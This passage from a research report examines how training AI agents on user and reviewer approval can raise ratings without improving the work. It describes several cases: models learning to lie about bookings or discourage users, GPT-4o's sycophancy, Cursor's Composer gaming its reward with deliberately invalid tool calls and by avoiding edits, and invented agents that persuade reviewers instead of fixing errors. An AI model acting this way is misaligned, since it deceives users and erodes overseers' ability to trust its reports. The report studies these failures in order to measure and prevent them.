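The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed conventional safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests and so could have given developers false confidence. They then had GPT-4o mini remove conversations in which the model's behaviour looked harmful. The filter often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

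All the users were simulated, and their ratings followed instructions that the researchers had written. The researchers call one setting, in which users asked whether to try something risky, unrealistic. The results therefore don't indicate how many real users would reward such behaviour, but they do show that a model can learn it even if few users reward it. The researchers found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

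Williams and colleagues expect this kind of targeting to be harder when paid annotators give the ratings, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator. A person who reviews an agent's work is more like the users in their study, because the agent can read the reviewer's earlier comments. If its developer trains it on reviewers' approvals, the agent could learn which reviewers check the totals and which look only at the layout.

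### Training on users' follow-up corrections

Developers can also train on the follow-up messages in which users explain what was wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations and classified 27% of user messages as renewed attempts with feedback. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. This broad category includes clarifications and implicit feedback, so its share is unsurprisingly much larger than the figure of under 4% that Sharma and colleagues cite.

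The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, had a small Llama model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers using the user's next message. They then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewritten answer to the original. For comparison, they trained another copy on new answers the model had generated without seeing the message or its earlier attempt, which is equivalent to an unaided retry. The table shows how often, in percent, judge models preferred each version's answers to a reference model's. The first column of results is for real users' requests, and the other two are for standard benchmarks.

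| Training | Users' requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten after feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Training without the users' comments would have produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained on users' requests. On the two benchmarks, the comments added about one point or less. Much of the remaining gain may come from a filter that discarded rewritten answers when a reward model preferred the original. Without any filtering, the gain on users' requests was only 2.5 points. Ten people also compared answers and preferred the trained model's to the original model's 73% of the time. Both this comparison and the judge models' verdicts measure approval.

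Jin and colleagues measured correctness in a separate experiment on mathematics. Simulated users pointed out the faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong solutions without correcting it. After training on the revised solutions, the model's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. These questions have known answers, so the improvement does not depend on human judgment. But the experiment did not compare this training with training on retries made without feedback. The simulated users also relied on errors that human annotators had already marked, and real users make more mistakes.

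Another method does without rewritten answers. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely each word of its original answer would have been. Each word then receives the score

log (probability with the next message / probability without it)

If the next message halves a word's probability, the score is −0.69 and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. If a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence and complains, the word "yes" can keep a good score while the rest of the sentence is penalised. An unrelated message, such as a new arithmetic question, leaves the scores close to zero.

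The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations and tested them on benchmarks. The results for two of the models, in percent, show why it matters what a benchmark measures. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use other models to judge the answers. IFEval checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro consists of questions with known answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
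|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The smaller model's answers to general requests became much more attractive to the judge, but its knowledge did not improve and it got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The larger model improved slightly in all these areas. When the researchers replaced the selected conversations with random ones, the larger model's gains in mathematics, coding and knowledge disappeared. The training did not seriously damage correctness, although the users in these conversations must sometimes have been wrong.

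Neither study checked whether the users whose messages supplied the training data had got what they needed. The benchmarks test only whether the model became more capable in general. RELIEF comes closer, because an agent tested whether the retrained models' websites worked, though training on users' written comments had mixed results. In addition to what users write in the chat, *ThoughtTrace* (2026) trains on answers rewritten using their recorded thoughts about why they were dissatisfied. This could recover feedback that people don't bother to type, but the instruction for rewriting is still to satisfy the user better.

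Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' messages may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method cannot distinguish harmful from useful feedback. After only 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. Such fast adaptation is useful for style preferences, but a model could adapt just as quickly to a user who dislikes hearing about errors.

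## Records of agents and products in use

The training experiments mostly relied on simulated users or participants in short studies. Records of real use cover far more people over many months, but nobody assigned the tasks or reviewers at random, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

The most detailed public records concern code. On GitHub, a website for developing software, people and agents propose a change to a project by opening a pull request. Others can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it. A maintainer then merges it into the project's code, which is a form of approval, or closes it. The widely used AIDev dataset contains more than 450,000 pull requests by coding agents such as OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Its records of popular projects run to July 2025, so the agents in them are well behind current ones.

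### Reviewers who get used to an agent

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used AIDev to find out whether people review agents' code less carefully as they gain experience with it. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, and ordered their 11,429 reviews by experience. The table compares the first tenth with the last. An inline comment is one attached to particular lines of code.

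| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that ask for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

More than half of the reviews contained only comments, so an approval rate of 28% does not mean that reviewers rejected the other 72%. The 14.5-point rise is the difference between two extremes. Between the earlier and later parts of each reviewer's record, approval rose 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often over time, and 28% approved less often.

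Greater leniency towards everyone doesn't explain the rise in approval of agents' changes, because approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects for comparison. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's (30.7% versus 37.8%). By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. The size of the changes stayed about the same, so it doesn't explain the rise either.

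The main alternative explanation is that the agents improved, since their developers updated them during 2025. Better code would raise approval of agents' changes without affecting approval of human changes. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the better explanation because scrutiny fell as approval rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with stable rates wrote about as many as before. But reviewers comment less on better code, so improved agents could produce the same pattern. The number of comments is also only a rough measure of how closely someone read the code.

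Two further checks don't settle whether approval rose because reviewers changed or because the agents improved. For individual reviewers, experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two are hard to separate because experience only increases with time. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by between 9 and 10 points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. That suggests a change in the reviewers, but the three agents may also have improved at a similar pace. Some reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent, since the person who requests a change can also be the one who reviews it.

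Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a direct measure of code quality, which would be needed to choose between these explanations. An independent check could compare early and late changes. If reviewers had become careless, they should have approved a larger share of equally obvious faults in the late changes. If the agents had improved, the late changes should have contained fewer faults when submitted.

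### After a reviewer asks for changes

Most agent pull requests never go through a visible revision round. In the data that *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) analyses, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agent pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones.

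In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent pull requests to see what happened before the merge.

| What happened before the merge | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible feedback followed by a revision | 288 | 79.1% |
| A reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised its work | 28 | 7.7% |
| A reviewer changed the code personally | 28 | 7.7% |
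| Unclear | 20 | 5.5% |

When people stepped in, they were as likely to finish the work themselves as to have the agent do it. Merge records count both cases as successes for the agent. The interventions often concerned missing tests, the configuration of automatic checks or a project's conventions, and less often the code's main purpose. Such review brings a change closer to what the project requires but may leave faults that keep the code from serving that purpose.

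Copilot and Devin accounted for 54 of the 56 pull requests in which a reviewer intervened, while only one of the 167 by Codex was among them. Codex may have needed just as much correction, because a developer can correct an agent in private before opening the pull request, and GitHub then shows only the finished version.

When agents revise their work in public, the process looks much like review among people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that agent and human pull requests that needed revision both had a median of two further commits (saved sets of changes). Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds when reviewing agents' code than when reviewing human code.

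Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the comments had any effect. They required that a later change address at least one comment and still be present when the maintainers merged the code. Human reviews of human code met this standard more often than conversations with an AI agent as author or reviewer. The standard usefully excludes changes that someone made and then undid, but it doesn't show whether the lasting changes were right.

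Revised work often gets merged, but the records don't provide a reliable success rate for revision. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that maintainers merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Having at least one review was the best predictor of a merge, while the number of commits predicted little after controlling for other factors. They also read 60 pull requests and classified 32 as "actionable review loops", in which a reviewer gave concrete feedback and the agent made targeted revisions. Maintainers merged 30 of those 32.

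The 94% is not a success rate for revisions in general, because the sample contained equal numbers of merged and unmerged pull requests and the researchers classified each by what had decided its outcome. They would have put an exchange that broke down over the design under "design disagreement", a category in which maintainers merged none of the ten pull requests. Reviewers may also save their comments for changes they already consider promising.

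Longer exchanges may be a sign of trouble. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found slightly more review comments and revisions on unmerged pull requests than on merged ones. The differences were small, and neither count significantly predicted whether a pull request was merged.

Agents sometimes never respond to feedback. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) defines "ghosting" as a rejected pull request that received human feedback but no new commit for more than 14 days afterwards. The measured rate was 3.8% in a sample of 2,364 pull requests with human feedback and reached 10% for Codex, although the abstract says that agents "frequently fail" at iterative refinement and that this leads to ghosting. The true rate may be higher, because the definition leaves out pull requests that are still open. The dataset also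 doesn't record whether an agent was working by itself or at someone's request, and in some cases the person who started the task may have lost interest.

Rejection is also a poor measure of failure, because counting every rejection as bad work could greatly overstate how often agents make mistakes. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found clear evidence of an agent's mistake in 35.7%. Another 31.2% failed for reasons such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% contained no explanation.

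### Faults that appear after the merge

Faults found later are better evidence about goal achievement than the decision to merge. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs to merged agent pull requests. They first listed every later pull request that was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether each one repaired the agent's specific change.

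The first step found a possible fix for 22.9% of the agents' changes, but the second confirmed one for only 4.5%. Counting every later fix to the same file would have overstated the problem about fivefold. Over a shared period, 3.68% of agents' changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39).

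Within a project, pull requests with more commits before the merge were more likely to need a fix afterward. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a confirmed fix, after adjusting for the number of files. Difficult tasks need more commits and also produce more faults, so this result does not show that revision rounds are useless or harmful.

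An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that agents submit 60 easy changes and 40 hard ones. Without review, 5% of the easy changes and 30% of the hard ones would contain a fault, and review halves both rates. Reviewers examine 30 of the hard changes and 10 of the easy ones. Then

faults in reviewed changes = 30 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.025 = 4.75 out of 40, or 11.9%

faults in unreviewed changes = 10 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.05 = 5.5 out of 60, or 9.2%

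The reviewed changes have a higher fault rate (11.9%, against 9.2% for the unreviewed ones) even though review prevented half of the faults they would otherwise have had. A researcher with only the records would see these two rates but not how the reviewed changes would have turned out without review. Statistical adjustment helps only if the records contain a good measure of difficulty, and the number of files is a crude one.

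The comparison between agents and people has the same weakness, because developers decide which tasks to give an agent. If they keep the difficult tasks, the odds of 1.62 understate how much worse agents would do on the same work. If they hand over tasks that nobody understands well, the figure overstates it.

Agents can also rank differently depending on how later problems are measured. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and counted reverts, which undo a change. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often as human changes. Yet in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 5.5% of Codex's changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 3.7% of Devin's. Projects may revert changes that break something important but repair those that are useful apart from a mistake.

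Both measures also depend on someone noticing the fault. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) avoids this by running an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. The checker found problems that the fixes had introduced, and the paper concludes that a merge is not a reliable sign of good code. Most of the problems were "code smells", signs of poor structure that make code harder to maintain. Code with such problems may still achieve the task's goal, so these results don't measure goal achievement either.

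### More code and less human review at one company

Companies can link their review records to data on who used AI and when. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used such data from a software company to analyse 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer publicly set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

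| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output doubled, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with their coworkers' output in the same month, they estimated that using AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once. The researchers also checked whether developers had reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

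The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before. Reviewers may therefore have commented on a smaller share of pull requests because they lacked time, rather than because they had come to trust the agent.

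Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to remove the whole change. When fewer people read the code, faults may go unnoticed for longer.

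The number of bug fixes is less reassuring. For the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimated that each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes, 2.1 times as many new features and 1.4 times as many reverts as they would have without AI. The additional fixes might have cleared up old problems or repaired new AI-written code, but the researchers could not tell which because they had no data from the company's issue tracker.

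They also had no release records. A release is a version of the software delivered to users, and it usually combines many changes. Counting releases can show whether extra code reaches users, but faulty releases count the same as good ones, and the count stays the same if a team puts twice as many changes into each release. Neither reverts nor releases can show whether the software did more of what its users needed.

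The company cut back human review without an obvious rise in reverts, but this does not show that human review had contributed little. Automated review replaced much of it, so the company did not test what happens without review. The company also did not choose at random which pull requests would skip human review. Human and automated review may also have different effects. In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions by human reviewers but only 16.6% of those by AI reviewers.

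### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The code review records show how people judge an agent, but not what happens when those judgements influence its training. OpenAI gave an unusually open account of one such case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic.

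OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the withdrawal, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The model's answers had become supportive but insincere. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) adds that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

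The second account explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of fresher data and of memory, which lets the model draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

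The company had several chances to notice the problem before the launch.

| Check before the launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users, judged by their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
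| A specific test for sycophancy | None was part of the launch process |

The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update used as a reward. A model that had learned to please users would do well in it. The experts' impressions depended less on the reward, but OpenAI gave them less weight than the users' approval and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

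OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish figures or report an experiment that removed only the new reward signal, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem. The case is better evidence that a change can get good approval figures even when the developer considers it harmful. It also concerns chats, so it may not carry over to agent work.

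OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers' impressions more weight and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Like the shopping adviser's ratings after the outcome, long-term satisfaction helps only with faults that users eventually discover.

### Training a coding agent on live use

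Cursor, whose coding agent is one of those in AIDev, trains its own model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor gives users the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests the new version. If the results are good, it releases that version and starts again. One cycle takes about five hours.

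The company had already applied the method to Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe using records of which suggestions people accepted and rejected. Composer carries out longer tasks, for which developers usually train models in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training on live use avoids simulating the person.

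In a comparison between versions of Composer, the new training made the agent's edits stay in the user's code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post does not give the number of users or the uncertainty of these figures. Counting the edits that stay in the code is a better measure than counting clicks on "accept", because the user has more time to find a fault. But most feedback reached Cursor within an hour of the edit, and edits with unnoticed faults also stay in the code.

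The training also led to reward hacking. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns one point and failure loses one. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, while a discarded example loses nothing. Cursor removed the incentive by counting invalid calls as failures.

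The other case was harder to recognise because an agent should ask questions when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit, and the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start work. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

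Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are more tempting in live training but harder to get away with, because real users want to get something done and are less likely to accept what would pass on a benchmark. They add that each attempt then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for the two cases they describe, since a user can easily see that the agent has not edited anything. It is less convincing for faults the user cannot see, such as those the student programmers missed in the RLHF experiment.

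According to the post, a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". Cursor's measures come close to doing this when users test the code soon after receiving it, but an error can remain in a project for months before someone runs the code that contains it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between replies, making feedback less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. A complete result is also longer and harder to check, so the feedback may show more clearly what the user thinks of the work without being a more accurate measure of whether it is right.

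## How to measure the two effects apart

Records of deployed agents can show that approval rose without showing whether the work improved. An experiment can separate the two effects if it measures both and controls what the agent learns from the reviewer. Suppose a company tests an agent that prepares spending reports like the finance manager's, with up to three versions of each.

To measure goal achievement, two accountants independently add up the invoices for every task and settle any disagreements before the agent writes any reports. A report achieves the goal if all its totals match theirs. Neither the agent nor the reviewers see these totals, because an agent could copy them and a real manager wouldn't have them. People who adjust the agent between trials must not see them either, or they would start adjusting it to match them.

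After every round, the researchers record whether the reviewer approved the report and whether it passed the check. If they checked only the last version, they would not see that a report was right in round one and wrong in round three. From these records, they can calculate how often revisions correct wrong reports, how often they make right ones wrong, and how many wrong reports the reviewer approves.

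### Five arms

The researchers assign each task at random to one of five conditions, or arms. This avoids the problem in the code review records, where harder changes may have received more review. In every arm, a reviewer judges each version and writes comments, and approval ends the process. The arms differ in what happens after a rejection.

| Arm | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| No retry | Nothing, because the first version is final |
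| Unaided retry | The original task again, without a verdict or comments |
| Real feedback | The reviewer's comments |
| Feedback for another output | Comments that someone wrote on a different report for the same task |
| Planted error | Comments from a reviewer whose briefing contains one false fact |

The difference between unaided retries and no retry is the value of extra attempts, including the reviewer's choice of which version to accept. The difference between real feedback and unaided retries is what the comments add. This second comparison is the most important, and the experiment with freelance jobs lacked it. Seq@K and Pass@K allow a similar comparison for simulated reviewers.

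Comments on another report for the same task may contain useful facts, such as that the client wants refunds subtracted. If real feedback works better than these comments, the extra benefit comes from fitting the faults in this report. Comments from a different task would contain no useful facts, but the agent would probably notice that they didn't fit.

The planted error measures how much harm an agent does by obeying a mistaken reviewer. The researchers put the false fact in the reviewer's briefing instead of altering the comment on its way to the agent, so the reviewer believes the false fact and judges the next version by it.

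Approval is harder to compare across arms than goal achievement, because reviewers may become stricter when they see that the agent has ignored their comments and more generous when they think it has followed them. The researchers should therefore tell all reviewers in advance that the agent may not receive their comments. But expectations do not always affect ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better at a pointing task when it carried an AI label, but afterwards they rated their performance no higher than without the label.

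A second reviewer, who has not seen the dialogue and does not know the arm, then grades the final report. This splits the approval gap into two parts:

approval gap = (reviewer's approval − second reviewer's approval) + (second reviewer's approval − goal achievement)

The first bracket includes both the effect of the dialogue and the effect of giving one reviewer several chances to approve. The second bracket measures how much better the reports look than they are. The reports given to the second reviewer should include some correct ones written by the accountants, to show how often this reviewer rejects good work.

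A language model can serve as the second reviewer if researchers test it first. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade workplace briefs and found that layout affected its scores. Briefs from one arm of the study had more headings, which would have biased the comparison, so they removed all formatting before the final grading. They also compared the model's scores with human ratings of 107 briefs.

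### Results for three invented agents

The table shows possible results of such a study, in percent of tasks. One agent improves its work, one only persuades reviewers, and one does both.

| Measure and arm | Improving agent | Persuasive agent | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achieved: no retry | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Goal achieved: unaided retry | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Goal achieved: feedback for another output | 42 | 34 | 42 |
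| Goal achieved: real feedback | 52 | 34 | 52 |
| Goal achieved: planted error | 48 | 34 | 38 |
| Reviewer approves: unaided retry | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Reviewer approves: real feedback | 70 | 80 | 88 |
| Second reviewer approves: unaided retry | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Second reviewer approves: real feedback | 61 | 50 | 74 |

All three agents get 34% of reports right on the first try, and retrying without comments raises this to 40%. Comparing only the improving agent's first and last versions would attribute 18 percentage points to feedback instead of 12, because it would include the six points gained from retrying alone.

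Feedback written for another output raises the improving agent's score by 2 points over unaided retries, while real feedback raises it by 12. Most of the benefit therefore depends on comments about the faults in the agent's own report. The persuasive agent stays at 34% with either kind of feedback. This is lower than its score with unaided retries because it rewords and defends its first report instead of starting again.

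With the planted error, the improving agent scores 4 points lower than with real feedback, and the mixed agent scores 14 points lower. The mixed agent apparently follows false claims as readily as true ones. The persuasive agent's score does not drop, but only because it never acts on the substance of a comment. A small drop in this arm is a good sign only if the agent also benefits from real feedback.

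With unaided retries, the reviewer approves 62% of reports and the second reviewer approves 54%. This 8-point difference comes from the reviewer's repeated chances to approve, since the agent has no comments to answer. With real feedback, the difference between the two reviewers is 9 points for the improving agent, 30 for the persuasive agent and 14 for the mixed agent. The dialogue therefore accounts for about 22 points of the persuasive agent's approval rate.

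The mixed agent also writes reports that look better than they are. If the second reviewer approves 90% of correct reports, that accounts for 47 of the mixed agent's 52. The other 27 approvals must have gone to the agent's 48 wrong reports, a false acceptance rate of 56%. The same calculation gives 29% for the improving agent.

A company that looked only at approval would prefer the persuasive agent to the improving one, even though the persuasive agent gets 18 fewer reports right per hundred.

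### How many tasks the study needs

Small differences between arms can arise by chance. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. If p₁ and p₂ are the goal achievement rates in two arms, the number of tasks each arm needs is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 tasks per arm. Detecting a rise from 40% to 52%, as with the improving agent, takes about 270. Detecting a five-point change in the approval gap takes about 1,680 tasks per arm if reviewers approve wrong outputs in 24% of tasks and reject right ones in 6%, as in the earlier table of 100 outputs.

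Five arms of 1,530 tasks make 7,650 in total. If a review takes 20 minutes, the first round alone needs 2,550 hours of reviewers' time. Researchers can reduce this by running the same tasks in every arm. Many reports are easy enough to come out right in both arms or hard enough to come out wrong in both, and these reveal nothing about the difference. If b is the share of tasks that succeed only with feedback and c the share that succeed only without it, the number of tasks is approximately

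n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Suppose b is 12.5% and c is 7.5%, again a difference of five points. The study then needs about 620 tasks, each run once in every arm, for a total of 3,100 runs instead of 7,650. If success in one arm were unrelated to success in the other, it would still need 1,530 tasks. The saving therefore depends on how consistently each task is easy or hard across arms.

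The arms can share the same first report, so that a lucky first attempt doesn't favour one of them. But each copy needs a different reviewer, because someone who has already found the duplicate invoice will look for it again. Each reviewer should also work in every arm, on a different task each time. Otherwise, one reviewer's unusual strictness could be mistaken for an effect of the feedback.

### Tests or maintainers

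The accountants' totals are an unusually reliable check. Most checks make errors, which usually hide part of the effect. Suppose a check passes 20% of wrong outputs and fails 5% of right ones. If the share of right outputs rises from 40% to 52%, the share that passes rises only from 50% to 59%, and the study needs about 480 tasks per arm instead of 270 to detect the difference. The problem is worse if the check makes more errors in one arm than in the other, for example because feedback teaches the agent what the tests measure.

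In programming, automated tests can be a worse check than a reviewer. METR asked maintainers to judge agents' code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and counted all other changes as failures. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points below the test score. To allow for noise, METR divided the maintainers' rates by 68%, the rate at which they accepted human-written changes that had already been merged. This reduced the difference to 24 points.

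The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject agents' work about as often as people's work, which METR could not test. But the agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores under a more lenient standard, which accepted any change that maintainers estimated was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Around 85% of the human changes met that standard.

The tests seldom rejected valid work. METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 programming issues, and found only one issue where this had happened. Other tests may reject valid work more often. OpenAI warns that tests from real pull requests can reject good solutions because developers wrote them to validate one particular change.

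Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a repeatable check (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and non-blockers, such as readability. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker; otherwise, it gets a weighted score for all the criteria it meets.

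Some of the methods would also be useful in a study of feedback. Agents have to write their own tests, which the graders run on the original, faulty code. If the tests pass there, they cannot detect the fault. Before using a set of criteria, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past it and checks that a correct but unusual one passes. Other checks limit how much unrelated code the agent may change.

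Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements the agent could have inferred from the task and existing code. If the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place, the agent has to fix both. The finance manager's agent would have failed such a criterion if it had corrected only the figures the manager asked about.

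At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and from third place to sixth among the eight models listed. The choice of check can determine which agent looks better, although in this case the tasks changed as well as the criteria.

Even human-written changes that projects had merged were often not good enough to serve as reference solutions. In version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of the tasks. In one case, an automated audit found a security flaw in the merged code.

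FrontierCode still partly measures approval. In one task from the first version, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of longer warnings and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Whether this counts as missing the goal depends on whether the client also wants code that is easy to maintain. A study of feedback should therefore report results on behaviour separately from results on style, especially as a language model grades much of the code quality. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents work on each task autonomously, so the benchmark cannot measure the effect of revision rounds.

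### Waiting for later outcomes

Defects, continued use and the client's results are more direct measures of the goal than a check on delivery, but they are slow to appear and noisy. In the records of merged agent changes, only 4.5% needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. A study would need about 6,000 changes per arm to detect a fall from 4.5% to 3.5%, and about 1,000 per arm even if feedback halved the rate. A client's sales or costs also depend on things other than the quality of the agent's work.

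A shorter delay can still be informative. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tracked whether accepted code suggestions were still in programmers' files 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it. Suggestions from the two models that made programmers faster stayed in the files more often than those from a weaker model, although one of those two models had the lowest acceptance rate.

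The timing of the measurement can also change what a study measures. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI help held an average of 27.3 of 64 discs at the end of a game, compared with 21.5 for people without help. In later rounds without AI, the difference between the groups was 0.25 discs and could easily be due to chance. The AI helped people get better results while they were using it, but those early scores were a misleading measure of how well people had learned the task.

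### When ratings and results disagree

Studies of people working with language models have often measured both satisfaction and results, and the two do not always agree. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava et al., 2022) introduced HALIE, a framework that compares users' own ratings with independent measures. In one experiment, 350 people solved crosswords with help from one of four early language models.

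| Model | Helpfulness (1–5) | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 47% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 56% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 55% |

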